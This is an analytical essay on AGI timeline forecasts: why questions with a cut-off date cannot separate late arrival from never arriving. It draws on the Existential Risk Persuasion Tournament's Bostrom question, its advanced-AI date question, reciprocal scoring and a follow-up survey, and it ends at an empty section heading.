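# AGI forecasting questions with a cut-off date, and what the remaining probability means

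## What a question with a cut-off date asks and leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do all or most human intellectual work at least as well as people do. The term has no agreed definition, so every forecaster has to supply one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists polls as far back as 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build such a system. Many forecasts since then stop at a set date, such as 2030, 2050 or 2100.

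A forecaster who gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2100 has not said how the other 25% divides between AGI arriving later and AGI never arriving. It could all belong to either outcome. A reader therefore can't tell from this forecast alone whether the forecaster doubts that AGI will ever come or expects slow progress.

Some notation helps. Write F(t) for the cumulative probability, the chance that AGI has arrived by date t. The horizon, H, is the last date the question covers, here the end of 2100. The remainder, R, is the probability left after the horizon:

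R = 1 − F(H)

The remainder has two parts. Late arrival is the chance that AGI comes after the horizon, and never is the chance that it comes at no date at all, whatever the reason. If F(∞) stands for the chance that AGI arrives at some date or other, however distant, then

late arrival = F(∞) − F(H)

never = 1 − F(∞)

and the two add up to R. A question that stops at 2100 does not collect F(∞). Asking about more years before 2100 does not help much either, since every one of those answers lies on the near side of the horizon.

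Two invented forecasters, Mara and Tom, illustrate this. Mara thinks progress may be slow but AGI is certain by 2200. Tom thinks that if AGI has not come by 2100, it never will.

| Probability of AGI | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 5% | 5% |
| By 2050 | 40% | 40% |
| By 2100 | 75% | 75% |
| By 2200 | 100% | 75% |
| At any date | 100% | 75% |
| Late arrival | 25% | 0% |
| Never | 0% | 25% |

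On a questionnaire about 2030, 2050 and 2100 they would hand in identical forms. They would also earn identical scores, whatever happened by 2100.

Real forecasters differ in this way too. In January 2023, eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) gave probabilities for AGI, which they defined as a system able to pass a hard version of the Turing test. In this version, judges try seriously to identify the machine, and the human it competes against is in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. Two of the eight, listed as F6 and F7, gave 65% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, though they differed somewhat on 2030. The group also asked each member when the probability would reach 90%. F7 answered 2250. F6 named no year and put the chance of AGI ever arriving between 80% and 90%, because some catastrophe other than misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend)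 might come first. So at least half of F7's remaining 20% is for AGI arriving after 2100, while at least half of F6's is for AGI never arriving, a difference that their answers for 2050 and 2100 don't show.

### Three ways to ask

The simplest format is a yes/no question about a fixed year, sometimes repeated for several years. Each answer gives one point on F(t). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used this format for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Its superforecasters, who had a record of accuracy on short-run questions, gave a median of about 75% for 2100.

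Fixing the years can also change how large the remaining probability looks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, many of whom forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a year for each. The fixed-years group put a 50% chance 34 years away, compared with 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group. The same team had found this effect in earlier surveys and does not know which version is more accurate. Some of the apparent doubt about AGI by a given year may therefore come from the question's format.

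In a second format, forecasters give a whole distribution over dates. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, they drag sliders to shape a bell curve over a range of dates, and can combine several curves. Within the range, this gives far more detail than three yes/no answers. The range often has an open upper bound, meaning that part of the curve may run past the last date shown. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform collects only the total probability beyond that bound, not how it is spread across dates, and scores it as it would a yes/no question.

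When a question resolves as later than its cut-off date, the resolution does not show whether the event will ever happen. In one of Metaculus's own examples, the question was when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly, with 29 March 2022 as the upper bound. No booster had flown by then, so the question resolved as later than that date. One did fly in April 2023, but the resolution would have been the same if SpaceX had scrapped the booster. When Metaculus first introduced open bounds, it told users in *Numerical question updates* that on a question about supersonic transport, any resolution after 2030 would earn the same points and "can be considered 'never.'" That is harmless as a scoring rule, but it is a mistake to assume that forecasters who put probability after 2030 believe the event will never happen.

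The third format splits the question into whether AGI will arrive and, if so, when. Metaculus offers a general version, in which a yes/no question leads to a separate date question for each outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they would expect this to happen if it does. AGI here meant a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050.

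A two-part question separates two beliefs that the other formats combine. But the "whether" half of the LEAP question also has a cut-off date, so the remaining 20% includes both arrival from 2100 onward and no arrival at all. A two-part question isolates the probability of "never" only if its first part asks about arrival at any date.

### Surveys that offered "never"

Asking about "never" directly is not hard, and people have done it. In 2006 the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College polled its participants on the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the results from the organisers. Of 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Had the options ended at "not within 50 years", the organisers would have recorded 81% for that answer and missed an even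 split inside it. (These are shares of people, of course, which is a different thing from one person's probabilities.)

Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, drew 170 responses about a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents named the year, up to 5000, in which the probability of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or ticked a box marked "never". Two people ticked "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. Ticking it for 90% means only that the respondent saw more than a 10% chance that such a machine would never exist, not that they thought it impossible. About one respondent in six held this fairly mild view.

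When a survey has no "never" option, some respondents enter a very distant date instead. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey about five scenarios for advanced AI, 15 of the 164 people who completed it gave at least one forecast of more than 5,000 years. The researchers counted these forecasts as "never", and some participants confirmed in the comments that they meant this. Other respondents may give a nearer date even though they would have chosen "never". One version of the survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which was about a different event, did not let respondents choose "never", and the researchers suspect that this made the forecasts earlier and less reliable.

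### Which median?

"The median year" can also mean more than one thing. Suppose Mara and Tom also agree that the probability of AGI reaches 37.5% in 2048 and 50% in 2060. The unconditional median is the date by which the probability of arrival reaches 50%, allowing for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive. For both of them, it is 2060.

A conditional median is calculated only over the outcomes in which AGI arrives, either by a given date or at all. If we assume that AGI arrives by 2100, only 75 percentage points of probability count. Half of that is 37.5, so the conditional median is 2048, again for both. If we assume only that AGI arrives at some date, all 100 of Mara's points count and her median is 2060. Tom's median is still 2048, earlier than Mara's, because the 25% chance he gives to AGI never coming is excluded and only his other 75 points count.

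The gap between the conditional and unconditional medians grows as the chance that AGI ever arrives shrinks. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving has no unconditional median, because the probability never reaches 50%, but could still answer "2048" when asked when AGI will arrive if it ever does. A headline that reported only the year would wrongly suggest that this person expects AGI by 2048.

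The 2050 in the LEAP result is a conditional median, so readers need to consider it together with the 80% that precedes it. Müller and Bostrom's published dates have the same problem to a lesser extent. Their averages exclude "never" answers, so the median year of 2075 for the 90% mark describes only the respondents who thought the probability would reach 90%.

### What can put AGI in "never"

People might never build AGI, for several quite different reasons. A catastrophe could kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to do the research. Governments could ban the work permanently. People could abandon the project because it costs too much or because they no longer want the result. Or it could be impossible to build a machine that meets the definition.

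XPT forecasters raised most of these. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects the arguments their teams wrote down, including extinction or catastrophe from other causes, deliberate slowdowns, the need for new breakthroughs, and the possibility that humanity lives in a simulation in which AGI cannot be built. Hadshar reasonably classes them all as arguments for longer timelines, but most could lead to AGI arriving after the cut-off date or never arriving. A ban may be lifted in 2130 or stay in place forever, and a missing breakthrough may come in 2150 or not at all. So a forecaster's reasons don't show how the remaining probability divides between late arrival and never either, unless the forecaster also says how permanent the obstacle is.

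The wording of a question can exclude some of these futures. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption", and Grace and colleagues used nearly the same words in their question about machines outperforming people at every task. This assumption excludes most catastrophes and arguably a ban on research. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that people could build but choose not to use still counts as having arrived. Under those rules, answering "never" comes close to claiming that such a machine cannot be built. By contrast, F6's "never" in the Samotsvety forecast was about catastrophe. The remaining probabilities from two surveys are directly comparable only if they could include the same outcomes.

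### Who gives the answers, and who needs the split

Many of these numbers come from superforecasters, a term that can lead readers to expect too much accuracy. Hadshar uses it for experienced forecasters who were accurate on shorter-term questions, mainly about geopolitics and economics, in tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme. Hadshar sees limited evidence that this accuracy carries over to technical subjects such as AI, or to events decades away. The XPT brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but only some of the experts specialised in AI.

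Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, note that AI researchers know the subject but lack forecasting skill, that superforecasters have the reverse problem, and that nobody has an empirical basis for weighting one group against the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 XPT questions that have since resolved, and reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. This short-run evidence counts against the superforecasters' early dates more than against their view of what happens after 2100, which no result can yet test. A forecast that AGI will never arrive is even harder to test, because AGI's arrival would refute it but it can't be confirmed at any date.

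How the probability remaining after 2100 is divided hardly matters for decisions about the next ten years. Mara and Tom agree on every date up to 2100, so they have no reason to disagree about a policy for the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful on any timeline, such as building up a government's ability to evaluate AI systems, from policies that make sense only on a particular one. Strict near-term safety rules suit a short timeline to AGI, and waiting to see what happens to jobs suits a longer one. The choice between them depends on how much probability falls in the coming years and decades.

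Mara and Tom's disagreement matters for longer plans. Suppose someone wants to endow an institution to oversee AGI and intends it to last two centuries. If 2100 passes without AGI, Mara will think the institution is about to be needed, and Tom will think the money would do more good elsewhere. Tom's reason for expecting no AGI also matters, because a lasting ban would still have to be enforced in 2150, whereas nobody would have to do anything if AGI were impossible.

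## The 2022 tournament question on whether Nick Bostrom will say AGI exists

The superforecasters' 75% for 2100 comes from question 51 of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. The remaining 25% may therefore include the possibility that AGI arrives by 2100 but Bostrom doesn't say so, as well as the possibilities that it arrives later or never.

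### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to see whether experts and superforecasters could change each other's minds about threats to humanity. It also wanted forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 from the same people, so that researchers could check whether those who are accurate over two years are also accurate over thirty. The 169 participants worked through 59 questions, some of which, including question 51, had several dates.

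*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and after another round of debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. The results are therefore medians of individual answers, and no team had to agree on a number. Forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

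Each team also wrote a rationale, which summarised the arguments its members had made for higher and lower forecasts, and good rationales could win prizes. Prizes for persuasion carry an obvious danger, since a fluent team can talk others into something false. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for this kind of tournament that came out three months before the XPT began, proposed to count persuasion only when it made readers more accurate:

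persuasiveness = average of (p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

Here p is a reader's forecast before seeing the rationale, Δ is how much the forecast changes afterward, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rationale moves a reader from 40% to 60%. The rationale scores 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 if the event happens and −0.20 if it doesn't. This is hard to apply to the last part of question 51 because y may stay unknown until 2100.

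Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. In the same discussion, one participant recalled that feedback from others often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten nearly everything that wasn't in their own notes.

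### Bostrom as the judge

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and ran it until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience. His institute published the plan by Karger and colleagues as a technical report. As a well-informed judge, Bostrom can consider all the evidence, which is an advantage over any fixed list of tests for AGI. Such a list can give the wrong answer, because a system might pass every test without being general, or nobody might run one of them.

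The price is that forecasters now have to predict two things, whether AGI arrives and whether Bostrom says so. Write A for the chance that AGI, by whatever standard Bostrom applies, arrives by 2100, and s for the chance that he affirms it by then if it does. Leaving aside the possibility that he affirms it too early,

P(yes) = A × s

The superforecasters' median for P(yes) was 74.8%. If s is 100%, A is also 74.8%, and the remaining 25.2% is the probability that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. If s is 90%, A rises to 83.1%, and that probability falls to 16.9%. If s is 74.8%, the forecaster is certain of AGI by 2100, and the entire 25.2% is the probability that Bostrom won't say it exists.

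How large s can be depends mostly on what happens to the question if Bostrom dies. He was born on 10 March 1973, according to Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom*, so he would be 57 at the end of 2030, 77 at the end of 2050 and 127 at the end of 2100. The oldest person on record died at 122.

Hadshar labels the question "Probability of Bostrom affirming AGI" and gives no rule for a year in which he is dead or silent. If only his own words count and silence means "no", then AGI arriving in 2085 would almost certainly produce a "no", and much of the remaining probability would reflect the chance that AGI arrives after his death. If somebody else may judge in his place, the question is nearly the same as asking whether AGI exists. If his death would void the question, forecasters should consider only futures in which he can still speak, which are unlikely by 2100.

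Forecasters do not seem to have treated Bostrom's death as decisive. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of an affirmation by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, which puts 54.3 percentage points in a period that begins when he is 77. Under the strictest rule, most of that would have to fall in the first twenty years or so, so the probability would have to rise much faster than in the three decades before 2050. One argument from Team 344 accompanied forecasts of 100% for both 2050 and 2100, which make no allowance for the ordinary chance that a man dies before he is 77. Some forecasters may have expected medicine to keep him alive, but it is more likely that most of them answered a question about AGI and treated Bostrom as a stand-in for informed opinion.

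### The forecasts and what they leave over

Hadshar gives these medians. Group sizes are ranges because not everyone answered for every date. The last column is 100% minus the 2100 figure.

| Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Domain experts (AI) | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% | 13% |

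The "all experts" row includes the AI specialists, along with people who work on nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. Fewer than half of the tournament's 80 superforecasters answered question 51, and at most 15 of its 89 experts did, so the expert groups are too small for the difference between their two rows to be meaningful. With five AI experts, the median is the middle person's answer, and that may be a different person for each date. If the middle expert for 2100 had written 80%, the median could have dropped to 80% and the remainder grown from 13% to 20%.

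The gap between superforecasters and experts is larger, and it is tempting to read the superforecasters' 25.2% as a sign that more of them think AGI will never come. A little arithmetic weakens that reading. Suppose 2050 passes without an affirmation. Superforecasters then have 79.5 points left, of which 54.3 fall before 2100, so they would give a 68% chance of an affirmation in the second half of the century. For all experts the same sum gives 72%, and for the AI experts 76%. The groups are much closer here than they are about 2050, where the experts' figures are more than double the superforecasters'. So a good part of the superforecasters' larger remainder comes from a slower start. (Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what any individual believes.)

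Even if the tournament had asked people to divide their remainders between late arrival and never, the medians of the two parts might not add up to the median remainder. In an invented example, one forecaster puts 40% on late arrival and 0% on never, a second puts 0% on late arrival and 25% on never, and a third puts 5% on each. Their remainders are 40%, 25% and 10%, so the median remainder is 25%. But the medians for late arrival and never are both 5%, which add up to 10%. To divide a group's remainder properly, one would need each person's own division of it.

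### What a "no" in 2100 could mean

The teams' written rationales come closest to such a division. Team 343 listed four obstacles in one sentence of its rationale for question 51: existential risks, slow scientific progress, unknown theoretical impossibilities, and "Nick Bostrom Convincing". Slow progress would delay AGI, and a theoretical impossibility would prevent it. An existential catastrophe would also prevent AGI, at least if it killed everyone. If the obstacle were convincing Bostrom, AGI could already have existed for years.

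Most of the other doubts that Hadshar quotes are about difficulty, which suggests a late arrival. Some members of Team 336 thought AGI would take far more research than adding hardware and refining algorithms, but was "not impossible". A member of Team 343 thought the last 5% of the problem would be much harder than the first 95%. Team 337 pointed out that predictions of the future tend to be too optimistic, and connected this with forecasts of close to 0% for 2030, 15–40% for 2050 and about 70% for 2100. That argument is a reason to doubt early dates, but not to think that AGI will never appear.

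Team 336 raised the possibility that we live in a simulation, which is a clear reason AGI might never be built. The team borrowed the idea from Bostrom himself and suggested that an AI running the simulation might want to stop us from building a full AI of our own.

Catastrophe is harder to classify as late arrival or never. Team 344 thought the most likely way to get a "no" in 2050 or later was a disaster, not caused by AI, that set humanity back "by years or decades". A setback of that length would delay AGI. Among catastrophes, only extinction or a permanent collapse would prevent it. War is even harder to classify because, as Team 339 observed, it could halt progress or speed it up through an arms race.

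Other forecasts from the tournament give a rough limit on how much of the remaining probability extinction could explain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 9% chance of a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Someone who held the median views on both extinction and question 51 could attribute at most one of the 25.2 points to extinction before 2100, leaving at least 24 for other explanations. The median expert gave 6% for extinction and 20% for catastrophe, so for an expert with an 85% forecast, extinction could explain up to 6 of the 15 points. The figure would be lower if that expert expected AI to cause the extinction, since AGI would probably have arrived first.

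Another weakness in the question is that AGI could arrive without Bostrom ever saying it exists. It could destroy humanity before he commented on it, but less dramatic reasons are more likely. He might be dead, have lost interest, or hold AGI to a higher standard than everyone else does. He might also keep raising that standard as machines improve, as people have often done with AI.

The rationales that Hadshar quotes for question 51 show that forecasters had several of these routes in mind, and that at least one team distinguished between AGI existing and Bostrom accepting that it does. None of the quoted rationales gives a probability for any of the routes.

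### How to pay for a forecast about 2100

A forecaster who answers a question about 2100 will not normally live to collect the winnings, so the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. In Karger and colleagues' design, the organisers split good forecasters at random into separate teams. On every question that will take years to settle, they ask each forecaster for their own probability and a prediction of the other team's median. The organisers can score the prediction as soon as the other team has answered, but they have to wait for the outcome to score the probability.

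Suppose the penalty is the square of the error, and a forecaster thinks the other team's median for 2100 is equally likely to be 70% or 80%. Predicting 75% guarantees an error of 5 points and a penalty of 0.0025. Predicting 80% gives a penalty of either 0 or 0.01, which averages 0.005. Her best answer is the average of what she expects the other team to say, and her own view of AGI affects her pay only insofar as it helps her guess theirs.

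It should help, if the method works as intended. The other team's members are also skilled and studying the evidence, and she can't talk to them, so her best guide to their conclusions is to study the same evidence carefully herself. If everyone reasons this way, nobody gains by doing anything other than honest work. Game theorists call this an equilibrium.

Careful forecasting isn't the only way to win. If each team expected the other to write 50% for everything, 50% would be the winning answer, and neither team would need to research AI. The teams could also collude. Karger and colleagues wanted ground rules that would make lazy guessing and collusion impractical or unattractive, and they acknowledged that their reasoning fails unless organisers prevent both.

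The method has some experimental support. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) summarises a study that randomly assigned people to three groups. One group simply reported their beliefs, another earned money for accuracy about the real outcome, and the last earned money for predicting the forecasts of separately recruited superforecasters. Those paid to predict the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those who just reported their beliefs. They were slightly less accurate than those paid for real accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as each other. According to the summary, skilled forecasters may respond differently and may be better at colluding.

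This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to try. But the study could measure accuracy only on questions that had answers, so it can't show that the method works for events 78 years away. The tournament was meant to test Karger and colleagues' prediction that, as dates get more distant, forecasts of other people's forecasts lose accuracy more slowly than forecasts of the events themselves.

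The tournament did little to encourage forecasters to think about whether AGI might arrive after 2100 or never. Mara is certain of AGI by 2200, while Tom thinks it will never come if it hasn't come by 2100. The other team's median for 2100 would be 75% whether it was made up entirely of people like Mara or entirely of people like Tom. A forecaster who has to predict that median earns the same in both cases, so it would be a waste of her time to find out which kind of people she is up against.

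She does have a reason to think about some of the ways AGI might never arrive. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that a catastrophe ends civilisation for good before 2100, and an 83% chance of AGI by then if there is no such catastrophe. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.83 gives 74.7%, very near the superforecasters' actual median. She had to estimate the chance of catastrophe to get this figure. The other 15.3 percentage points of her remainder cover every future in which civilisation survives and AGI has not arrived by 2100. Whether AGI then arrives in 2130 or never does not affect her forecast or her pay.

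Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for reading a question the way others read it. A forecaster who considers Bostrom's age carefully might conclude that he has only a 40% chance of affirming AGI by 2100. If she expects everyone else to ignore his age, she should still predict a median of around 75%. Her own forecast may still be 40%, but the money doesn't help her persuade the others that she has read the question correctly.

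The gap in the tournament is frustrating because reciprocal scoring is unusually well suited to asking whether AGI will never arrive. An ordinary scoring rule can't reward a forecast of "never", since no date can confirm it, but reciprocal scoring can. Karger and colleagues recommended it for "questions that can never be objectively resolved", such as which explanation is most convincing. The organisers could have asked for the chance that AGI ever arrives, asked each team to predict the other's median, and paid out the same week. Combined with the 2100 figure, the answer would have shown how much of the remaining probability meant "after 2100" and how much meant "never".

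The answers would have deserved less trust than the forecasts for 2030. Karger and colleagues warn that teams may agree only because they share a misconception, and no later outcome would confirm a forecast of "never". An incentivised guess about the split would still have been better than none.

### Where the 2030 part stands

The first date, 2030, is now four years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists question 51 among those with a part that resolves that year, and gives the superforecasters' forecast as 1% and the AI experts' as 9%. There is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' number, because the same article reports that they gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so.

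In recent remarks, Bostrom has come closer to affirming that AGI exists. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes him telling *The London Standard* that the world appears to be "on the track towards" AGI. That phrase usually implies that the goal has not been reached, so in September 2025 he presumably thought that AGI did not yet exist.

Bostrom's homepage, in a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, had by March 2026 described the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off" and listed the governance of AGI as part of his work. A later version still includes the sentence about superintelligence and adds that so much is happening that keeping up with it could become a full-time job. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, so a person could easily believe both that it lies ahead and that AGI is already here. Bostrom does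 not say on his homepage whether AGI already exists.

In September 2026, NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026) summarised Bostrom's view as being that AI agents have attained human-like consciousness "for all practical purposes". That claim is about whether AI agents have experiences, while AGI is a matter of what a system can do. A dog, for example, is very probably conscious but lacks human-level general abilities.

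None of these statements affirms that AGI exists, but they show how much the question's resolution could depend on Bostrom's wording. If he says next year that AI agents can do nearly everything a person can, without using the term "AGI", someone will have to decide whether that counts.

The 2030 result will provide almost no information about how the remainder divides between late arrival and no arrival. If Bostrom says by then that AGI exists, the 2050 and 2100 parts also become "yes", and the 25.2% disappears without anyone learning how it was divided. If he doesn't, a superforecaster with the median forecasts who changes nothing else should divide 25.2 by 99, which raises the remainder to 25.5%. For an AI expert, the same step divides 13 by 91 and gives 14.3%. In both cases, the shares for late arrival and no arrival grow in the same proportion.

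## The same forecasters asked for a date, and asked again after the tournament

Question 44 of the tournament also asked about powerful AI, but it replaced Bostrom's judgment with four tests. It asked when the public would first know of a single AI system that had passed all of them. The system had to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields of expertise, do well on interview-level problems from APPS (a collection of programming exercises), and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of at most 100 hours of play. The organisers called such a system "advanced AI" rather than AGI.

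Hadshar ranks these criteria as harder than those of one Metaculus question and easier than those of another. The prediction market Manifold also hosts the harder question, under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The Turing test in that question lets participants send images and audio files as well as text.

Each forecaster gave percentiles instead of a single year. The 5th percentile is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the system will exist, and the 95th is the year by which that chance reaches 95%. The table shows each group's median answer.

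| Group | People | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| Domain experts (AI) | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

Taken at face value, these answers leave much less probability after 2100 than the Bostrom question did. The AI experts reach 95% in 2100, which leaves 5%, compared with 13% on the Bostrom question. All experts together leave slightly under 5%, compared with 15%. The superforecasters' figure for 2100 has to come from a curve through their three dates. A lognormal curve that starts in 2022 and passes through 2060 and 2120 gives 89% by 2100, so it leaves 11%, compared with 25.2%. (The same curve puts their 5th percentile at 2037, close to the 2035 they gave.)

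The superforecasters' middle date, 2060 in the table, is also earlier than their Bostrom forecasts imply. A straight line between those forecasts for 2050 and 2100 crosses 50% in about 2077, 17 years later. Hadshar concludes that, at face value, superforecasters consider advanced AI easier to reach than AGI by Bostrom's standard. That may be right, but the question format also tends to produce earlier dates. Question 44 asked for years at fixed probabilities, the format that gave Grace and colleagues their earlier dates.

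Some teams noticed that the system might exist without the question ever resolving, so "never" on this question could include a future with many very capable machines. Team 336 doubted that any developer would aim for exactly these four abilities, and thought the world might have to wait for a far more capable system that had them as a by-product. Even then, the team thought, its developers might not care whether it could win at *Montezuma's Revenge*. Team 338 similarly said that researchers might choose a different game. Team 343 thought AGI might change the world so radically that nobody could run the tests.

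### When no year is late enough

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that the system will never exist can't name a 95th-percentile date, because their probabilities for all future years add up to only 90%. This flaw in the percentile format affects anyone who puts "never" above 5%.

Team 338 wrote that the "high end forecast is that the goal is never achieved" because, over long periods, the chance of human extinction exceeds 5%. Most superforecasters would not have reached 5% from extinction alone. Their median was 1% by 2100, and at that rate the risk would take about four centuries to reach 5%. The median expert's forecast of 6% by 2100 is above 5%, but only extinction before the system arrives counts, and the experts expected the system by 2046. A forecaster who added some chance of a permanent ban, or of the tests never taking place, could pass 5% more easily.

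Hadshar gives no rule for how such a forecaster should have filled in the form. The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a public release of the tournament's data and code, includes notes on how the software handled percentiles, but they do not mention "never". The platform sometimes logged one person's percentiles a few seconds apart, so the code joins them into a single forecast, and in doing so it dropped a handful of valid forecasts. According to the notes, rerunning the code gives slightly different results because statistical programs store very large numbers differently. Some of those numbers could be distant years that stood for "never", but they could also be answers to the tournament's questions about quantities of computing power. The release includes the anonymous individual forecasts and the organisers' clarifications, so a researcher could look for such years.

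Without a rule, people with the same beliefs could give very different answers. Suppose Tom, who gives AGI a 75% chance by 2100 and no chance after that, thinks the same about advanced AI. He could enter the year 9999 and hope the organisers take it to mean "never". He could leave the box blank, though few superforecasters can have done this, because between 32 and 34 of them answered for each percentile. Or he could assume, without saying so, that the system will arrive, and work out his percentiles as shares of the 75% he gives to that outcome. His 95th percentile would then be the year in which his probability reaches 71.25%, or about 2094 if it rises evenly between 2060 and 2100.

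Mara, who is certain of arrival by 2200, would reach 95% in about 2180. Tom's date would be 86 years earlier, which would make him look more confident than Mara, although he thinks the system may never exist. A two-part question like LEAP's avoids this by first asking whether the event will happen, and then when.

The group medians also make the problem harder to see. In a group of 33 people, the median is the 17th answer in order, so 16 superforecasters could have entered "never" for the 95th percentile without moving the median from 2120. The other 17 must have given 2120 or an earlier year. If they applied the definition of a percentile strictly, each of them left at most 5% for everything after that year, including "never". That would put a useful limit on how many superforecasters seriously doubted that advanced AI would ever come, but the limit doesn't hold if some of them reasoned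 like Tom in the last case.

The Forecasting Research Institute lists the date question among those to watch in 2030. If a system passed all four tests by then, the date would fall in the earliest 5% of the superforecasters' range, and there would be no way to find out whether their latest dates were sensible.

### The survey after the tournament

From November 2022 to February 2023, the organisers surveyed the tournament's participants. Respondents were not paid for accuracy and did not work in teams. One question was about the probability of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant any scenario in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or in which AI transforms the world just as profoundly.

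Another question was about transformative AI by 2070. The survey defined this entirely by economic growth, as a year in which the world's real GDP is more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year. A further question, which didn't mention AI, was about growth above the same threshold by 2100. The median answers were as follows.

| Group | People | AGI by 2070 | Transformative AI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
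|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 78 | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 58–59 | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| Domain experts (AI) | 23 | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The percentages in the AGI column are much lower than the tournament's results. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' Bostrom forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives 42% for 2070, more than three times the survey's 13%. The survey figure is even below their 20.5% for 2050, although the survey allowed another twenty years. Experts as a whole also gave a higher probability for 2050 in the tournament (45.5%) than for 2070 in the survey (25%), as did the AI experts (46% and 20%). No consistent person could give such a pair of answers if both questions were about the same event.

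Some of the survey's answers also conflict with each other. Growth above 15% by 2070 also counts as growth above 15% by 2100, so the last column of the table should never be lower than the one before it. But it is lower for all three groups, and among the AI experts it is only a third as large. Taking medians could not produce this result if the same people answered both questions and each of them was consistent.

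The most likely reason is that the 2070 question attributed the growth to "transformative AI", while the 2100 question gave respondents a very large number and no cause. World GDP has never grown that fast, so the number looks absurd without an explanation.

Respondents also said how far they agreed with the statement "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, but only about 26% had given AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance. Among experts the figures were about 61% and 36%. The two extra years can explain little of the gap between these figures. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' probability rises by roughly one point a year after 2050, so two more years would bring only those already within a couple of points of 50% up to that level.

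A sizeable minority of respondents expressed more confidence that AGI would arrive when agreeing with the statement than in their numerical forecasts. Some may have agreed while privately giving it a 40% chance, since agreeing takes less commitment than writing down a number. Others may have switched to a looser idea of AGI, because the statement does not define the term.

### Why the survey figure was so much lower

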